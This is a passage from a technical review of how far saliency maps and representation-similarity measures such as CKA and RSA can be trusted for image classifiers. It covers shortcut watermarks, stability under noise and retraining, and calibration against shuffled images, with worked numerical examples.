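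The results also depend on the choice of method. Integrated gradients, the closely related Gradient SHAP and the basic version of layer-wise relevance propagation all multiply by the pixel's value or its difference from a baseline, which was black here. A pale watermark raises that factor whatever the model has learned. Clark and colleagues confirmed this by training new models, which were just as accurate, on the same pictures stored with 0 for white and 1 for black. For Gradient SHAP and basic relevance propagation, the watermark now lowered the ratio instead of raising it. The same happened with integrated gradients for the two groups of models that had seen watermarks in training. The other two methods, the deconvolutional network and another version of relevance propagation, still highlighted the watermark. Both alter the backward pass, and this change can itself reproduce the image.

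All five methods therefore had a known reason to copy conspicuous parts of the picture. They did not include plain gradients or Grad-CAM, and all the networks had the same small architecture. A second experiment on animals and vehicles, with the picture's overall lightness as the shortcut, gave similar results for every method except the deconvolutional network. There seems to be no published reply yet. Until someone repeats the experiment with signed maps, other methods and larger networks, it is safer to conclude that conspicuousness drives these five kinds of map than that it drives saliency maps in general.

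The finding that the 2019 Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag in the horse pictures still stands. Clark and colleagues did not retest that classifier, and Lapuschkin and colleagues had tested the tag directly as well as mapping the classifier's decisions. The map for their neural network focused on the horse and rider instead. Lapuschkin and colleagues used different propagation rules for the two classifiers, which may explain some of that difference, so the contrast is weaker evidence than it looks that maps can tell the two cases apart.

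The new results undermine conclusions drawn from a map by itself. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020), for example, trained a VGG-16 network on the same photographs and treated the watermark's high score as confirmation that the network used the shortcut. The watermark might have scored highly even if the network had not used it. To check for a similar shortcut, researchers can train a second model on data in which the watermark is equally common in every class, then compare the two models' maps. If both maps highlight the watermark, the first map is no evidence of a shortcut.

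### Use and information

Clark and colleagues raise a further difficulty that would remain even with perfectly faithful maps. A model trained on images with uninformative watermarks may still need to process the watermarks. If one covers a dog's ear, the model can recognise the ear better by subtracting the watermark. The watermark is then a suppressor, like the stray light in the two-pixel example at the start of this report.

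Let the label be $s = \pm 1$ and the noise $n = \pm 2$, independent of the label. The first input is $x_1 = s + n$, the second is $x_2 = n$, and a good model computes $x_1 - x_2$.

| Label $s$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_1 - x_2$ | Output with $x_2$ set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | −1 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | −3 | −2 | −1 | −3 |

Like the stray light, $x_2$ carries no information about the label. Yet setting $x_2$ to 0 gives the output the wrong sign in half the cases, so a deletion test will score a map higher for marking $x_2$.

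What a map should mark depends on whether people want to know what the model uses or what carries information about the label. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness*, want maps to show the latter and call current methods unfit for quality control. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built image benchmarks to measure how often maps mark uninformative pixels.

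They worry that someone who finds a suppressor on a map may "correct" a model that had nothing wrong with it by making it ignore the watermark, and so make it worse. But association with the label can't be the only requirement, because a map of every pixel associated with the label would be the same for all models trained on the same data and wouldn't explain any of them. Clark and colleagues therefore treat association with the label as necessary but not sufficient for a high score.

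Researchers can test whether a model uses a watermark without a saliency map, by painting over the watermark or adding it and recording the model's output. Counting how often the watermark occurs in each class of the training data shows whether it is informative, and this doesn't require a saliency map either.

| | More common in one class | Equally common in all classes |
|---|---|---|
| **Output changes** | Shortcut or genuine evidence | Suppressor, or a feature the model can't handle |
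| **Output stays the same** | Informative but unused | Irrelevant |

Telling a shortcut from genuine evidence in the upper left cell requires knowledge of the subject. A hospital tag and a fracture may predict the label equally well, in which case training rewards the network equally for using either one. Maps can still help identify features to test, though they are more likely to reveal a bright watermark than a blurred background.

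## Testing whether the map is stable

A stability test changes something that should not affect the prediction, then compares the saliency maps before and after. The change can be adding a little noise to the image, rewriting the model without changing its output probabilities, or retraining it from a different random initialization. Passing proves little, since an edge detector can pass even though it gives the same outline for every model. But if only one of the two maps highlights a watermark and the prediction is the same, the user needs to find out why the maps differ.

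### A slightly different image

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that barely noticeable changes to a dog photograph could make its saliency map look like that of a cat photograph. This worked for all six methods they tried, including integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation. The predicted class never changed, and the outputs typically changed by about 0.001.

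They trace the effect to curvature. The images that give a class the same output form a surface in image space. With only two pixels, the surface is a curve, like a contour line on a hiking map, and the gradient points uphill, perpendicular to it. Moving along the contour leaves the output unchanged, but the gradient turns as the contour bends. On a circular contour of radius $r$, a step of length $s$ turns the gradient by $s/r$ radians. A step of 0.1 turns it by about 29 degrees if the radius is 0.2, but by about 0.6 degrees if the radius is 10.

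Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the gradient, scaled to length 1, changes by at most the largest nearby curvature (one divided by the radius of the bend) times the distance travelled along the surface. If the surface is folded, that distance can be much longer than the straight line between the two images, so two nearly identical images can have very different gradients.

In a ReLU network the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at sharp edges, where the curvature is infinite and the bound says nothing. The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$, which equals $x_2 + \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, has such an edge where the pixels are equal. Its output is 1 at both (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1), but the gradient turns by 90 degrees between them. Replacing the ReLU with a smooth function called softplus,

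$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big)$$

rounds off the edge, and a smaller $\beta$ rounds it more.

| Function | Gradient at (1, 0.99) | Gradient at (0.99, 1) | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 90° |
| Softplus, $\beta = 10$ | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 5.7° |
| Softplus, $\beta = 1$ | (0.502, 0.498) | (0.498, 0.502) | 0.6° |

The remedy that requires the least computation is to make this replacement only while computing the map, which leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Dombrowski and colleagues found that a $\beta$ of around 1 works well and largely restores the original map of a tampered image. This method takes one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 for a similar effect. They also prove that the two methods are nearly equivalent for a network with a single layer.

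As with SmoothGrad, the smoothed map describes a neighbouring function instead of the model in use. At (1, 0), small changes to the second pixel don't affect the real output, but with $\beta = 1$ the smoothed gradient gives that pixel 27% of the total.

Training the model itself for low curvature avoids this mismatch. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) combined weight decay, which keeps the weights small, with softplus in place of ReLU and a penalty on how fast the slopes change from one image to the next. They trained small networks on CIFAR-10 and added noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the brightness range to the test images. The table gives the average correlation between the maps before and after the noise was added.

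| Map | Ordinary network | Low-curvature network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Moderate weight decay made the networks more accurate and their maps more stable, but any of the three measures reduced accuracy when applied very strongly.

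The table is useful for comparing networks across a row, where the method is the same, but not for choosing a method. The two most stable maps come from guided backpropagation and a version of relevance propagation that passes on only positive relevance, and both methods do badly in the randomisation test. A map that depends little on the model is less likely to change. Resistance to random noise also doesn't protect a map from deliberately chosen changes, since the 2019 experiments altered these two maps as well.

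### An equivalent model

Two models can give the same probabilities for every image and still have different maps. The constant-shift test compared one such pair. Another comes from adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit, as in the network with the distorted soccer-ball heatmaps. This adds the gradient of $g$ to every logit map, but $\exp(g)$ cancels from the probabilities:

$$\frac{\exp(S_c + g)}{\sum_k \exp(S_k + g)} = \frac{\exp(g)\exp(S_c)}{\exp(g)\sum_k \exp(S_k)} = P_c$$

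Suppose the "cat" logit is $2x_1$, the "dog" logit is $x_2$, and $g = 5x_3$, where the third pixel is irrelevant to both animals.

| Gradient of | Original model | After adding $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| "Cat" logit | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 5) |
| "Dog" logit | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 5) |
| "Cat" logit minus "dog" logit | (2, −1, 0) | (2, −1, 0) |

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that a single logit and its gradient mean nothing on their own. Adding the same function of the input, $g$, to every logit can change the gradients but not the probabilities, and the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities. People can also deliberately train a model to produce misleading maps while its predictions stay much the same.

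In ordinary networks, though, the logit maps do look meaningful. To explain this, Srinivas and Fleuret propose that $\exp(S_c(x))$ acts as a rough, unscaled estimate of how common an image like $x$ is among images of class $c$. The logit's gradient would then point towards more typical images of the class. They tested this by training a ResNet-18 on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 with an extra term that pulls the estimate towards the real distribution. The gradient maps became more structured, but accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. Pushing the estimate away made the maps less structured.

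If Srinivas and Fleuret are right, a map of the "husky" logit partly shows what makes the picture a typical husky, which may not be what separates it from a Shih-tzu. Deletion tests that record a logit would have the same problem, and Srinivas and Fleuret recommend recording the probability or accuracy instead.

Explaining the difference between two logits, as already recommended for gradient maps, also removes $g$ from integrated gradients and deletion curves. The subtraction has to come before any step that takes absolute values or discards negative values, so Grad-CAM has to be applied to the difference itself. With many classes, subtracting the average of all the logits also cancels $g$, but the map then no longer compares the class with a specific rival. Neither subtraction corrects for curvature.

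### The directions in which real images vary

Models can also agree on every real image and differ only on images that never occur. Suppose two neighbouring pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are always equal in real photographs. The models $x_1$, $x_2$ and $10x_1 - 9x_2$ then give identical outputs on real photographs, but their gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (10, −9). In these two pixels, real photographs vary only along the direction (1, 1), and each gradient's component in that direction is (0.5, 0.5). The rest of each gradient matters only for images in which the two pixels differ.

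Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, propose that a gradient-based map is meaningful only to the extent that it lies along the directions in which real images vary. They divide the length of the part of the map that lies along those directions by the length of the whole map. The result is 0.71 for the map (1, 0) and 0.05 for the map (10, −9).

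Finding these directions for photographs requires an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and rebuilds it from them. A slight change to one of those numbers alters the rebuilt image in one realistic direction. If the autoencoder uses $k$ numbers and the image has $d$, a random map scores about $\sqrt{k/d}$. Bordt and colleagues generated handwritten digits of 1,024 pixels from 10 numbers, so they knew the directions exactly, and a random map would score about 0.1. The gradient of an ordinary network scored 0.31, and gradient times input scored 0.40. For more complex images, such as those in CIFAR-10, they passed real images through an autoencoder, so the result depends on how well the autoencoder captures real variation.

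In a comparison of gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad on six datasets, including chest X-rays and retinal photographs, all four methods did better than chance and the plain gradient generally did worst. In a user study with CIFAR-10 images, people judged that gradient times input highlighted the object better than the gradient in 217 of 300 comparisons, and that the gradient did better in 36. These judgments are evidence about plausibility. Gradient times input contains traces of the image, which could account for people's preference and perhaps for some of the better alignment.

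Robust (adversarially trained) models did much better, with their gradients scoring 0.68 on the digits. In an ordinary network, the score started at chance, rose quickly, and then fell as training fitted the labels more closely. Adversarial training prevented the fall. This agrees with BlockMNIST, where the gradient maps of robust models marked only the digit. Bordt and colleagues prove that high accuracy isn't enough, since a classifier can make no errors and still have gradients at right angles to all realistic directions for nearly half of its images.

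They call alignment necessary for a good explanation but not sufficient, because a random map drawn from the realistic directions looks structured but has nothing to do with the model. Whether alignment is even necessary depends on the question. The model $10x_1 - 9x_2$ responds strongly when the two pixels differ, and an engineer worried about sensor faults or tampering needs a map that shows this. That part of the gradient is a distraction for someone who only wants to know what distinguishes real huskies from real Shih-tzus.

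### A retrained model

Training the same network again with a different random seed usually gives almost the same accuracy, but the maps can differ a great deal. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 networks of each type on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. For each image they divided the size of the average map by the size of the variation around it:

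$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert}$$

Here $\mu$ contains each pixel's mean score across the 30 networks, and $\sigma$ contains its standard deviation. When the ratio is below 1, the variation between networks is larger than the pattern they share.

| Map | VGG-19 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Gradient | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
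| Integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| LIME | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |

A ratio of 0.59 means the gradient maps of two such networks have a cosine similarity of only about 0.26. For Grad-CAM, whose ratio is 2.36, the similarity is about 0.85.

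Grad-CAM's lead is probably smaller than it looks. It normally drops negative scores, and maps without negative scores are somewhat alike even if they are random. Independent random numbers between 0 and 1 would have a ratio of 1.73, higher than Grad-CAM's on VGG-19. Woerl and colleagues did get a similar ranking when they measured structural similarity, but on only four images.

Fixing the starting weights, so that the networks differed only in the random choices made during training, raised the ratio for ResNet-18 gradients only slightly, from 0.69 to 0.83. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained 100 networks for each of three sources of randomness: the starting weights, the order of the images, and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. They compared maps only between models of nearly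 equal accuracy that gave an image the same class. Varying the starting weights generally produced the least similar maps on tables of measurements, but the three sources differed less on images.

The individual maps can still be correct, because two networks may rely on different parts of a dog, and faithful maps would then differ. But Woerl and colleagues consider a researcher who trains a classifier on tissue samples to learn what the disease looks like. For that purpose, anything that depends on the random seed is noise. Averaging the maps of 30 networks raises the ratio about 5.5-fold. For gradients and integrated gradients, the average is exactly the map of a combined model that averages the networks' logits, so it is a poor explanation of any one network.

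Coarser summaries of saliency maps vary less than the maps themselves. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) ranks image regions by their saliency scores and correlates the rankings over a dataset. These correlations stayed stable when the ResNet-50 and Inception v3 models were retrained with new seeds.

### The 2026 impossibility theorem

*The Attribution Impossibility* (May 2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once if the features are interchangeable enough. All three words have narrow meanings in the theorem. A faithful ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model's own scores do, a stable ranking is the same for every model, and a complete ranking decides every pair without ties. (The completeness of integrated gradients is unrelated.)

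The theorem requires only that, for any two features in a correlated group, some trained model scores the first higher and another scores the second higher. The models $x_1$ and $x_2$ from the example above meet this condition and are enough for the proof. A complete ranking must put one pixel first, and if it is also stable, it must put the same pixel first for both models. The ranking therefore contradicts the scores of one model.

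The paper argues that retrained models will rank each of two features as more important half the time if swapping the features leaves the data looking the same, the type of model can represent the swapped version of any solution, and training has no built-in preference for either feature. Correlation alone is not enough. In tabular data on breast tumours, two measures of cell size with a correlation of 0.98 changed places in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. Another pair with a correlation of 0.82 did so in only 2%, because one of the two was clearly more important.

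Image pixels only partly fit these assumptions. Neighbouring pixels are highly correlated, but a convolutional network slides one filter over the whole image, so it generally can't represent a version of itself with two pixels swapped. The argument that reversals are inevitable therefore doesn't apply. The theorem also concerns a feature's average importance over a dataset, whereas the pixel in row 40, column 60 may show an ear in one photograph and grass in the next. The experiments also mostly use tabular data.

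For a single image, however, the short proof needs only two retrained models that order two pixels differently, and the variation that Woerl and colleagues measured makes such models easy to find. The theorem matters more for whole regions that predict the label equally well, such as a hospital tag and a positioning marker that always appear together, than for adjacent pixels, whose order few people care about. Two networks may differ in which region they rely on, and then no fixed ranking of the tag and marker can be right for both networks.

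The solution is to give up one of the three properties. Someone who has to explain a deployed model should keep that model's ranking and accept that a retrained model may rank features differently. Someone studying the disease can average over many models and report ties. The paper recommends at least 25 models, which reduced reversals to below 1% on artificial data. But the two measures of cell size still swapped ranks 30% of the time when averaged over 25 models, compared with 45% for single models.

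### A test for images and retraining

1. Choose the output first. Use the difference between the logits of the predicted class and its closest rival, so that a function common to all the logits can't affect the map.
2. Add random noise with a standard deviation between 0.5% and 2.5% of the brightness range to about 20 copies of each image. Keep the copies for which the output hardly changes, and correlate their maps with the original map.
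3. Correlate the maps of different images of the same class as a control. If two unrelated huskies give maps with a correlation of 0.6, then 0.7 under noise is a poor result.
4. Retrain the network at least five times on the same data with new seeds. Keep the models whose accuracy is within a margin fixed beforehand, and use only images to which they all give the same class.
5. Add up the signed scores within regions chosen in advance, such as the tag, the object and the background, and divide them by the size of the whole map. For two regions, let $D$ be the difference between their scores in each of the $M$ models, with mean $\bar{D}$ and standard deviation $s$, and compute

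$$Z = \frac{|\bar{D}|}{s / \sqrt{M}}$$

6. Report a tie if $Z$ is too small. *The Attribution Impossibility* uses a threshold of 1.96, but with five models the correct value for a 5% error rate is 2.78. Differences of 0.3, −0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and −0.2 give $Z = 1.04$, so the five models don't settle which region matters more.
7. Where the maps of two models disagree about a region, paint over that region and run both models again. If the output falls only in the model whose map marked it, the models differ and the maps have correctly shown it. If both outputs respond alike, the disagreement comes from the map method, and its details are not safe to interpret.

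## Measuring representation geometry and checking the measurement

Two networks can give the same answers but have different saliency maps, and the maps alone don't show whether the networks work differently inside. Comparing their representations is more direct. If a layer has 512 units, its response to each image is a point in a 512-dimensional space, and a thousand images form a cloud of points. Representation geometry is the shape of that cloud. Researchers measure it to learn what a network distinguishes, or to judge whether two networks represent the same images similarly.

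### Collecting the representations

The procedure is short: choose the images and a layer, record the layer's numbers for every image, centre them, and measure.

The choice of images limits what the measurement can show. For example, measuring only photographs without watermarks can't show where watermarked ones would lie in the representation space. New images are safer to use than training images, which the network may have memorised.

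The choice of layer matters just as much. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small image classifiers to report several features at once, and the balance between the features differed between layers. The last layer before the logits is a natural choice for questions about the decision. Activations in a convolutional layer are usually averaged over the grid of each feature map, while for a vision transformer one can use the class token or the average of the patch tokens.

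With $n$ images and $d$ units, the result is a table $X$ with $n$ rows and $d$ columns. Centring subtracts each column's average from that column. Without it, a unit that gives about 100 for every image would dominate the similarities between images, even though it doesn't help tell them apart. To compare two models, their tables must cover the same images in the same order, but the models may have different numbers of units.

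### Principal components, distances, CKA and probes

Principal components show how one model's representations spread out. The first component is the direction in which the centred points vary most, the second is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. If the variances along them are $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$, the effective dimension is

$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

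It equals $d$ if all the variances are the same, and it is close to 1 if one direction dominates.

Units in one network have no counterparts in another, so representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares distances between images instead of matching units. *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes computing the distance between every pair of images in each model, then correlating the two tables of distances. A high correlation means that both models put the same pairs of images close together. The distance can be the straight-line (Euclidean) distance, or 1 minus the correlation between the two images' representations.

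Centred kernel alignment (CKA) addresses nearly the same question using products between rows instead of distances. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) gives the linear version for centred tables $X$ and $Y$:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F\, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Taking the dot product of each pair of rows in $X$ gives a table of similarities between images, and likewise for $Y$. *SOTAlign* (2026) proves that CKA is the cosine similarity of these two tables. The score is 1 if the models arrange the images identically, and 0 if no unit of one model correlates with any unit of the other. Rotating a representation or scaling it uniformly leaves the score unchanged.

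A probe reads a property from the representation, as in the tests on large-norm patches. It is usually a linear classifier, trained on some images and tested on others. Lampinen and colleagues also go in the opposite direction and predict the representation from the property. If $\phi_i$ is the centred representation of image $i$ and $\hat{\phi}_i$ is the best linear prediction of it from the property, the share of the variance that the property explains is

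$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert \phi_i - \hat{\phi}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert \phi_i \rVert^2}$$

A probe can be right every time about a property that explains only 1% of the variance.

### Four images and three models

Take four images. The first two have an easy property, such as a red background, and the first and third have a hard one, such as a particular shape. Write 1 if an image has the property and −1 if it doesn't:

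$$e = (1, 1, -1, -1), \qquad h = (1, -1, 1, -1)$$

Model A represents each image by the two numbers $(3e, h)$ and outputs $h$. Model B represents each image by $e$ and outputs $e$, and model C does the same with $h$.

| Image | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (3, −1) | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | (−3, 1) | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | (−3, −1) | −1 | −1 |

All the columns already average zero. For A and B, the product $Y^\top X$ is (12, 0), so the numerator of CKA is 144. The denominator is $\sqrt{36^2 + 4^2} \times 4 = 144.9$. For A and C, the product is (0, 4), so the numerator is 16 and the denominator is the same.

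| | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Images with the same answer | 50% | 100% |
| Linear CKA | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| RSA (correlation of Euclidean distances) | 0.998 | −0.44 |

On both measures, A scores as almost identical to the model it disagrees with on half the images, and as very different from the model it always agrees with. The easy property accounts for 90% of A's variance, which makes the effective dimension 1.22. A plot of the first principal component would show only the easy property. Yet A's answer depends only on the second number, and changing the first from 3 to −3 does not affect it.

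The squaring in CKA's formula sharpens the contrast. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) shows that it gives extra weight to directions with large variance. Normalised Bures similarity, a related score without the squaring, gives 0.95 and 0.32. After whitening, which rescales A's components to equal variance, A has a CKA of 0.71 with both models. But many components in a real network are noise, and whitening enlarges those too.

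### Easy and hard features in trained networks

Ordinary training can produce a network much like model A. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small example with 32 binary inputs and two outputs. The easy output repeated one input, and the hard one indicated whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. Both outputs were perfectly accurate on new inputs, and the network computed them from the same layer in the same way. In that layer, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature about 5%.

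A plot of the first two principal components shows two clusters, separated by the easy feature, and the hard feature isn't visible. In one of their 2024 experiments, Lampinen and colleagues passed only the first two components to the rest of the network. Its answers about the easy feature were still perfect, but its answers about the hard feature were no better than chance until the researchers included at least four components.

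RSA gave equally misleading results. A network trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained on the easy feature alone, and very different from those trained on the hard one alone. Networks trained on only the hard feature didn't even look particularly similar to one another. In another comparison, where each network learned several features, some networks trained on hard features looked more like networks that computed easy features of the same inputs than like other networks trained on the same task.

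Easy features take up more of the variance than hard ones partly because networks tend to learn them first, and features learned first take up more variance. In the 2024 experiments, the easy feature's variance kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was getting better at the hard feature. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Much of the remaining gap arises because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. For example, to report that exactly one of two inputs is on, it can check for "first but not second" or "second but not first", or it can check for "at least one" and rule out "both". These methods produce different intermediate patterns in the representation. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and counted the variance from every pattern of its inputs, the gap vanished.

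Two networks that compute the same function can therefore differ in geometry just because they learned features in a different order. This matters when comparing a network fine-tuned from ImageNet with one trained from scratch, since the fine-tuned network's geometry may still reflect its earlier task. How often a feature appears in the training data also affects geometry. Features present in 10% of the training examples explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of them, though the network computed all of them perfectly.

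The bias doesn't always favour the easy feature. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to classify the colour, texture and shape of an object in synthetic images. In plain convolutional networks, colour explained the most variance and was the easiest of the three to learn. In ResNets, shape explained the most, although colour was again the easiest to learn. With three objects in each image, colour and texture explained more variance than shape in both kinds of network. A correction that scales down the easy features would therefore be wrong for some networks.

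These networks are small and their tasks are artificial, which made it possible to give every feature an equal role. In an ordinary classifier, the features with the most variance may well matter more, but the experiments show that this can't be assumed.

### Unrelated models that look alike

Geometry can also match because the images are similar. Two photographs of the same beach have similar pixels, and almost any network, trained or not, will give them similar representations. A wide layer with random weights roughly preserves the dot products between images, up to a common scale. Before any non-linear step, two such layers therefore have nearly the same table of similarities as the pixels, and their CKA is close to 1 even though neither has learned anything. In 2022, Cui and colleagues proposed using regression to estimate how much of each table follows from the similarity of the inputs,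 then removing that part before comparing the tables.

Too few images cause another false match. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that CKA between unrelated representations isn't zero and grows with their width relative to the number of images. For two unrelated sets of normally distributed random numbers with effective dimension $D$, a short calculation gives a CKA of about

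$$\frac{D}{n + D}$$

where $D$ is the value one would measure with unlimited images.

| Effective dimension | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 500 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.05 |

A CKA of 0.4 may therefore be strong evidence of similarity or no evidence at all. In *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with uniformly distributed random numbers. The scores covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 1 as the number of samples and dimensions varied.

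Searching for the best-matching layers inflates similarity scores further. Many studies compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and the highest of 144 chance scores will usually be well above their average.

### Calibrating against shuffled images

Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling the images of one model, so that its representation of a dog may stand opposite the other model's representation of a car:

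1. Compute the score $s$ for the correct pairing. If the study reports the best pair of layers, $s$ is the score of that pair.
2. Shuffle the images of one model, using the same order in all its layers, and compute the score in exactly the same way. Repeat this $K$ times; Gröger and colleagues used 200 shuffles in their tests on random data.
3. Put all $K + 1$ scores in order and find the threshold $\tau$ at the 95th percentile.
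4. If the highest possible score is 1, compute

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau}\right)$$

An observed score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes 0.33. The share of scores at or above $s$, including $s$ itself, is a p-value.

The four-image example fails this test. A third of the possible shuffles of B's four images keep the same two pairs together and so give a CKA of 0.99. With 25 images of each kind, the CKA between A and B would still be 0.99, but the shuffled scores would average about 0.01. The resemblance would then be real, but it would still be a poor guide to whether the models give the same answers.

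Shuffling can't show whether a match comes from similar pixels, because it destroys that match along with any other. Two random networks can therefore pass the test easily. Gröger and colleagues also warn that the test's guarantee fails if images come in groups, such as several X-rays of each patient. Such data need shuffles that keep the groups intact.

Gröger and colleagues applied the calibration to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 claim that image and text models converge on a common representation as they improve. They compared 204 pairs, each with one vision model and one language model, on 1,024 captioned images. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. For a local measure, the share of each image's ten nearest neighbours that two models have in common, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. (For unrelated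 models, this share averages $k/(n-1)$ for $k$ neighbours and $n$ images, here about 1%.) They conclude that models increasingly agree on which images are neighbours, but that there is little evidence that they agree on the overall arrangement.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute the second half of this conclusion in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They argue that calibrating the best score over all layers can itself remove a real trend. Suppose one pair of layers from two models matches with a CKA of 0.5, and shuffling the images lowers it to 0.1. In a wider pair of layers, the correct and shuffled pairings both give 0.4. The best observed score is then 0.5 and the best shuffled score is 0.4, so the calibrated score is 0.17. Calibrating the first pair alone gives 0.44. The score over all layers is lower because the wider pair, which has only chance similarity, raises the threshold for the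 pair that matches.

For the LLaMA language models, Shi and colleagues found that calibrating the maximum changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When they used a fixed layer, either the middle or the last, calibration did not change the trend's sign. They consider overall convergence an open question, and the evidence supports that view. Both sides agree that raw scores need a baseline. The safest approach is to choose the layer before seeing any scores and calibrate only that layer.

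### A few images far from the rest

With a single unit per model, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the two units' activations. Suppose a unit outputs 1 for 50 images and −1 for another 50. If the output for one image changes from 1 to 50, the CKA between the old and new representations drops from 1 to 0.09, although a classifier that uses only the unit's sign would give the same 100 answers.

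Soares and colleagues took 10,000 representations from a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 and moved 2% of them in random directions. CKA eventually fell to nearly zero, although the other 98% hadn't moved. The large-norm patches in some vision transformers could have a similar effect on a comparison of patch representations, so the norms are worth checking before computing CKA.

CKA can also miss real differences between representations. If the images form two clusters that lie far apart, shuffling the points within one cluster leaves CKA close to 1, because the distance between the clusters dominates the score.

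Soares and colleagues propose measures based on order alone. Their triplet index is the share of image triplets on which two models agree about whether the second or third image is closer to the first. Without ties, unrelated models score 0.5 on average for any number of images or units, and a few distant points can't change the result much. But the index doesn't solve the problem of the easy feature. In the four-image example, A agrees with B on two thirds of the triplets and with C on one third.

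### One function, many geometries

How different can two representations be if the networks compute the same thing? Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked this out for networks with two linear layers. Such a network computes $W_2 W_1 x$, and its representation is $W_1 x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

$$(W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1)\, x = W_2 W_1 x$$

so the representation can change to $Q W_1 x$ while every output stays the same. If $Q$ only rotates the representation, CKA doesn't notice. If $Q$ stretches some directions more than others, the distances change.

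A ReLU network's representations can also change without changing its output. One can multiply a unit's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, or add a unit that responds to anything but has outgoing weights of zero. The first number in model A comes from a unit with zero outgoing weights. Braun and colleagues reshaped a handwritten-digit network's representations of 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants. The network's predicted class stayed the same for every training image.

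Braun and colleagues identify conditions under which geometry does follow the task. In two-layer linear networks, all solutions that keep the weights as small as possible have the same table of similarities, which depends only on the training data. Solutions that best withstand noise in the weights also share a single table. Accuracy on new data and resistance to noise in the input don't guarantee a shared table. Comparisons are therefore more trustworthy between networks trained in the same way, preferably with a method that keeps the weights small. The results on easy and hard features show that similarity doesn't measure shared function even in networks trained in the ordinary way.

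Symmetries in the images can also allow representations to differ in geometry while encoding the same information. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, consider four units that respond to directions around a circle. Their preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, and the whole set can start at any angle. If the first unit prefers 0 degrees, test images at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees each activate exactly one unit, and the similarity between any two images is 0. If it prefers 45 degrees, each image activates two units, and neighbouring images have a similarity of 0.5. The linear CKA between the two arrangements on these four images is only 0.82, even though a later layer can recover the direction perfectly from either one.

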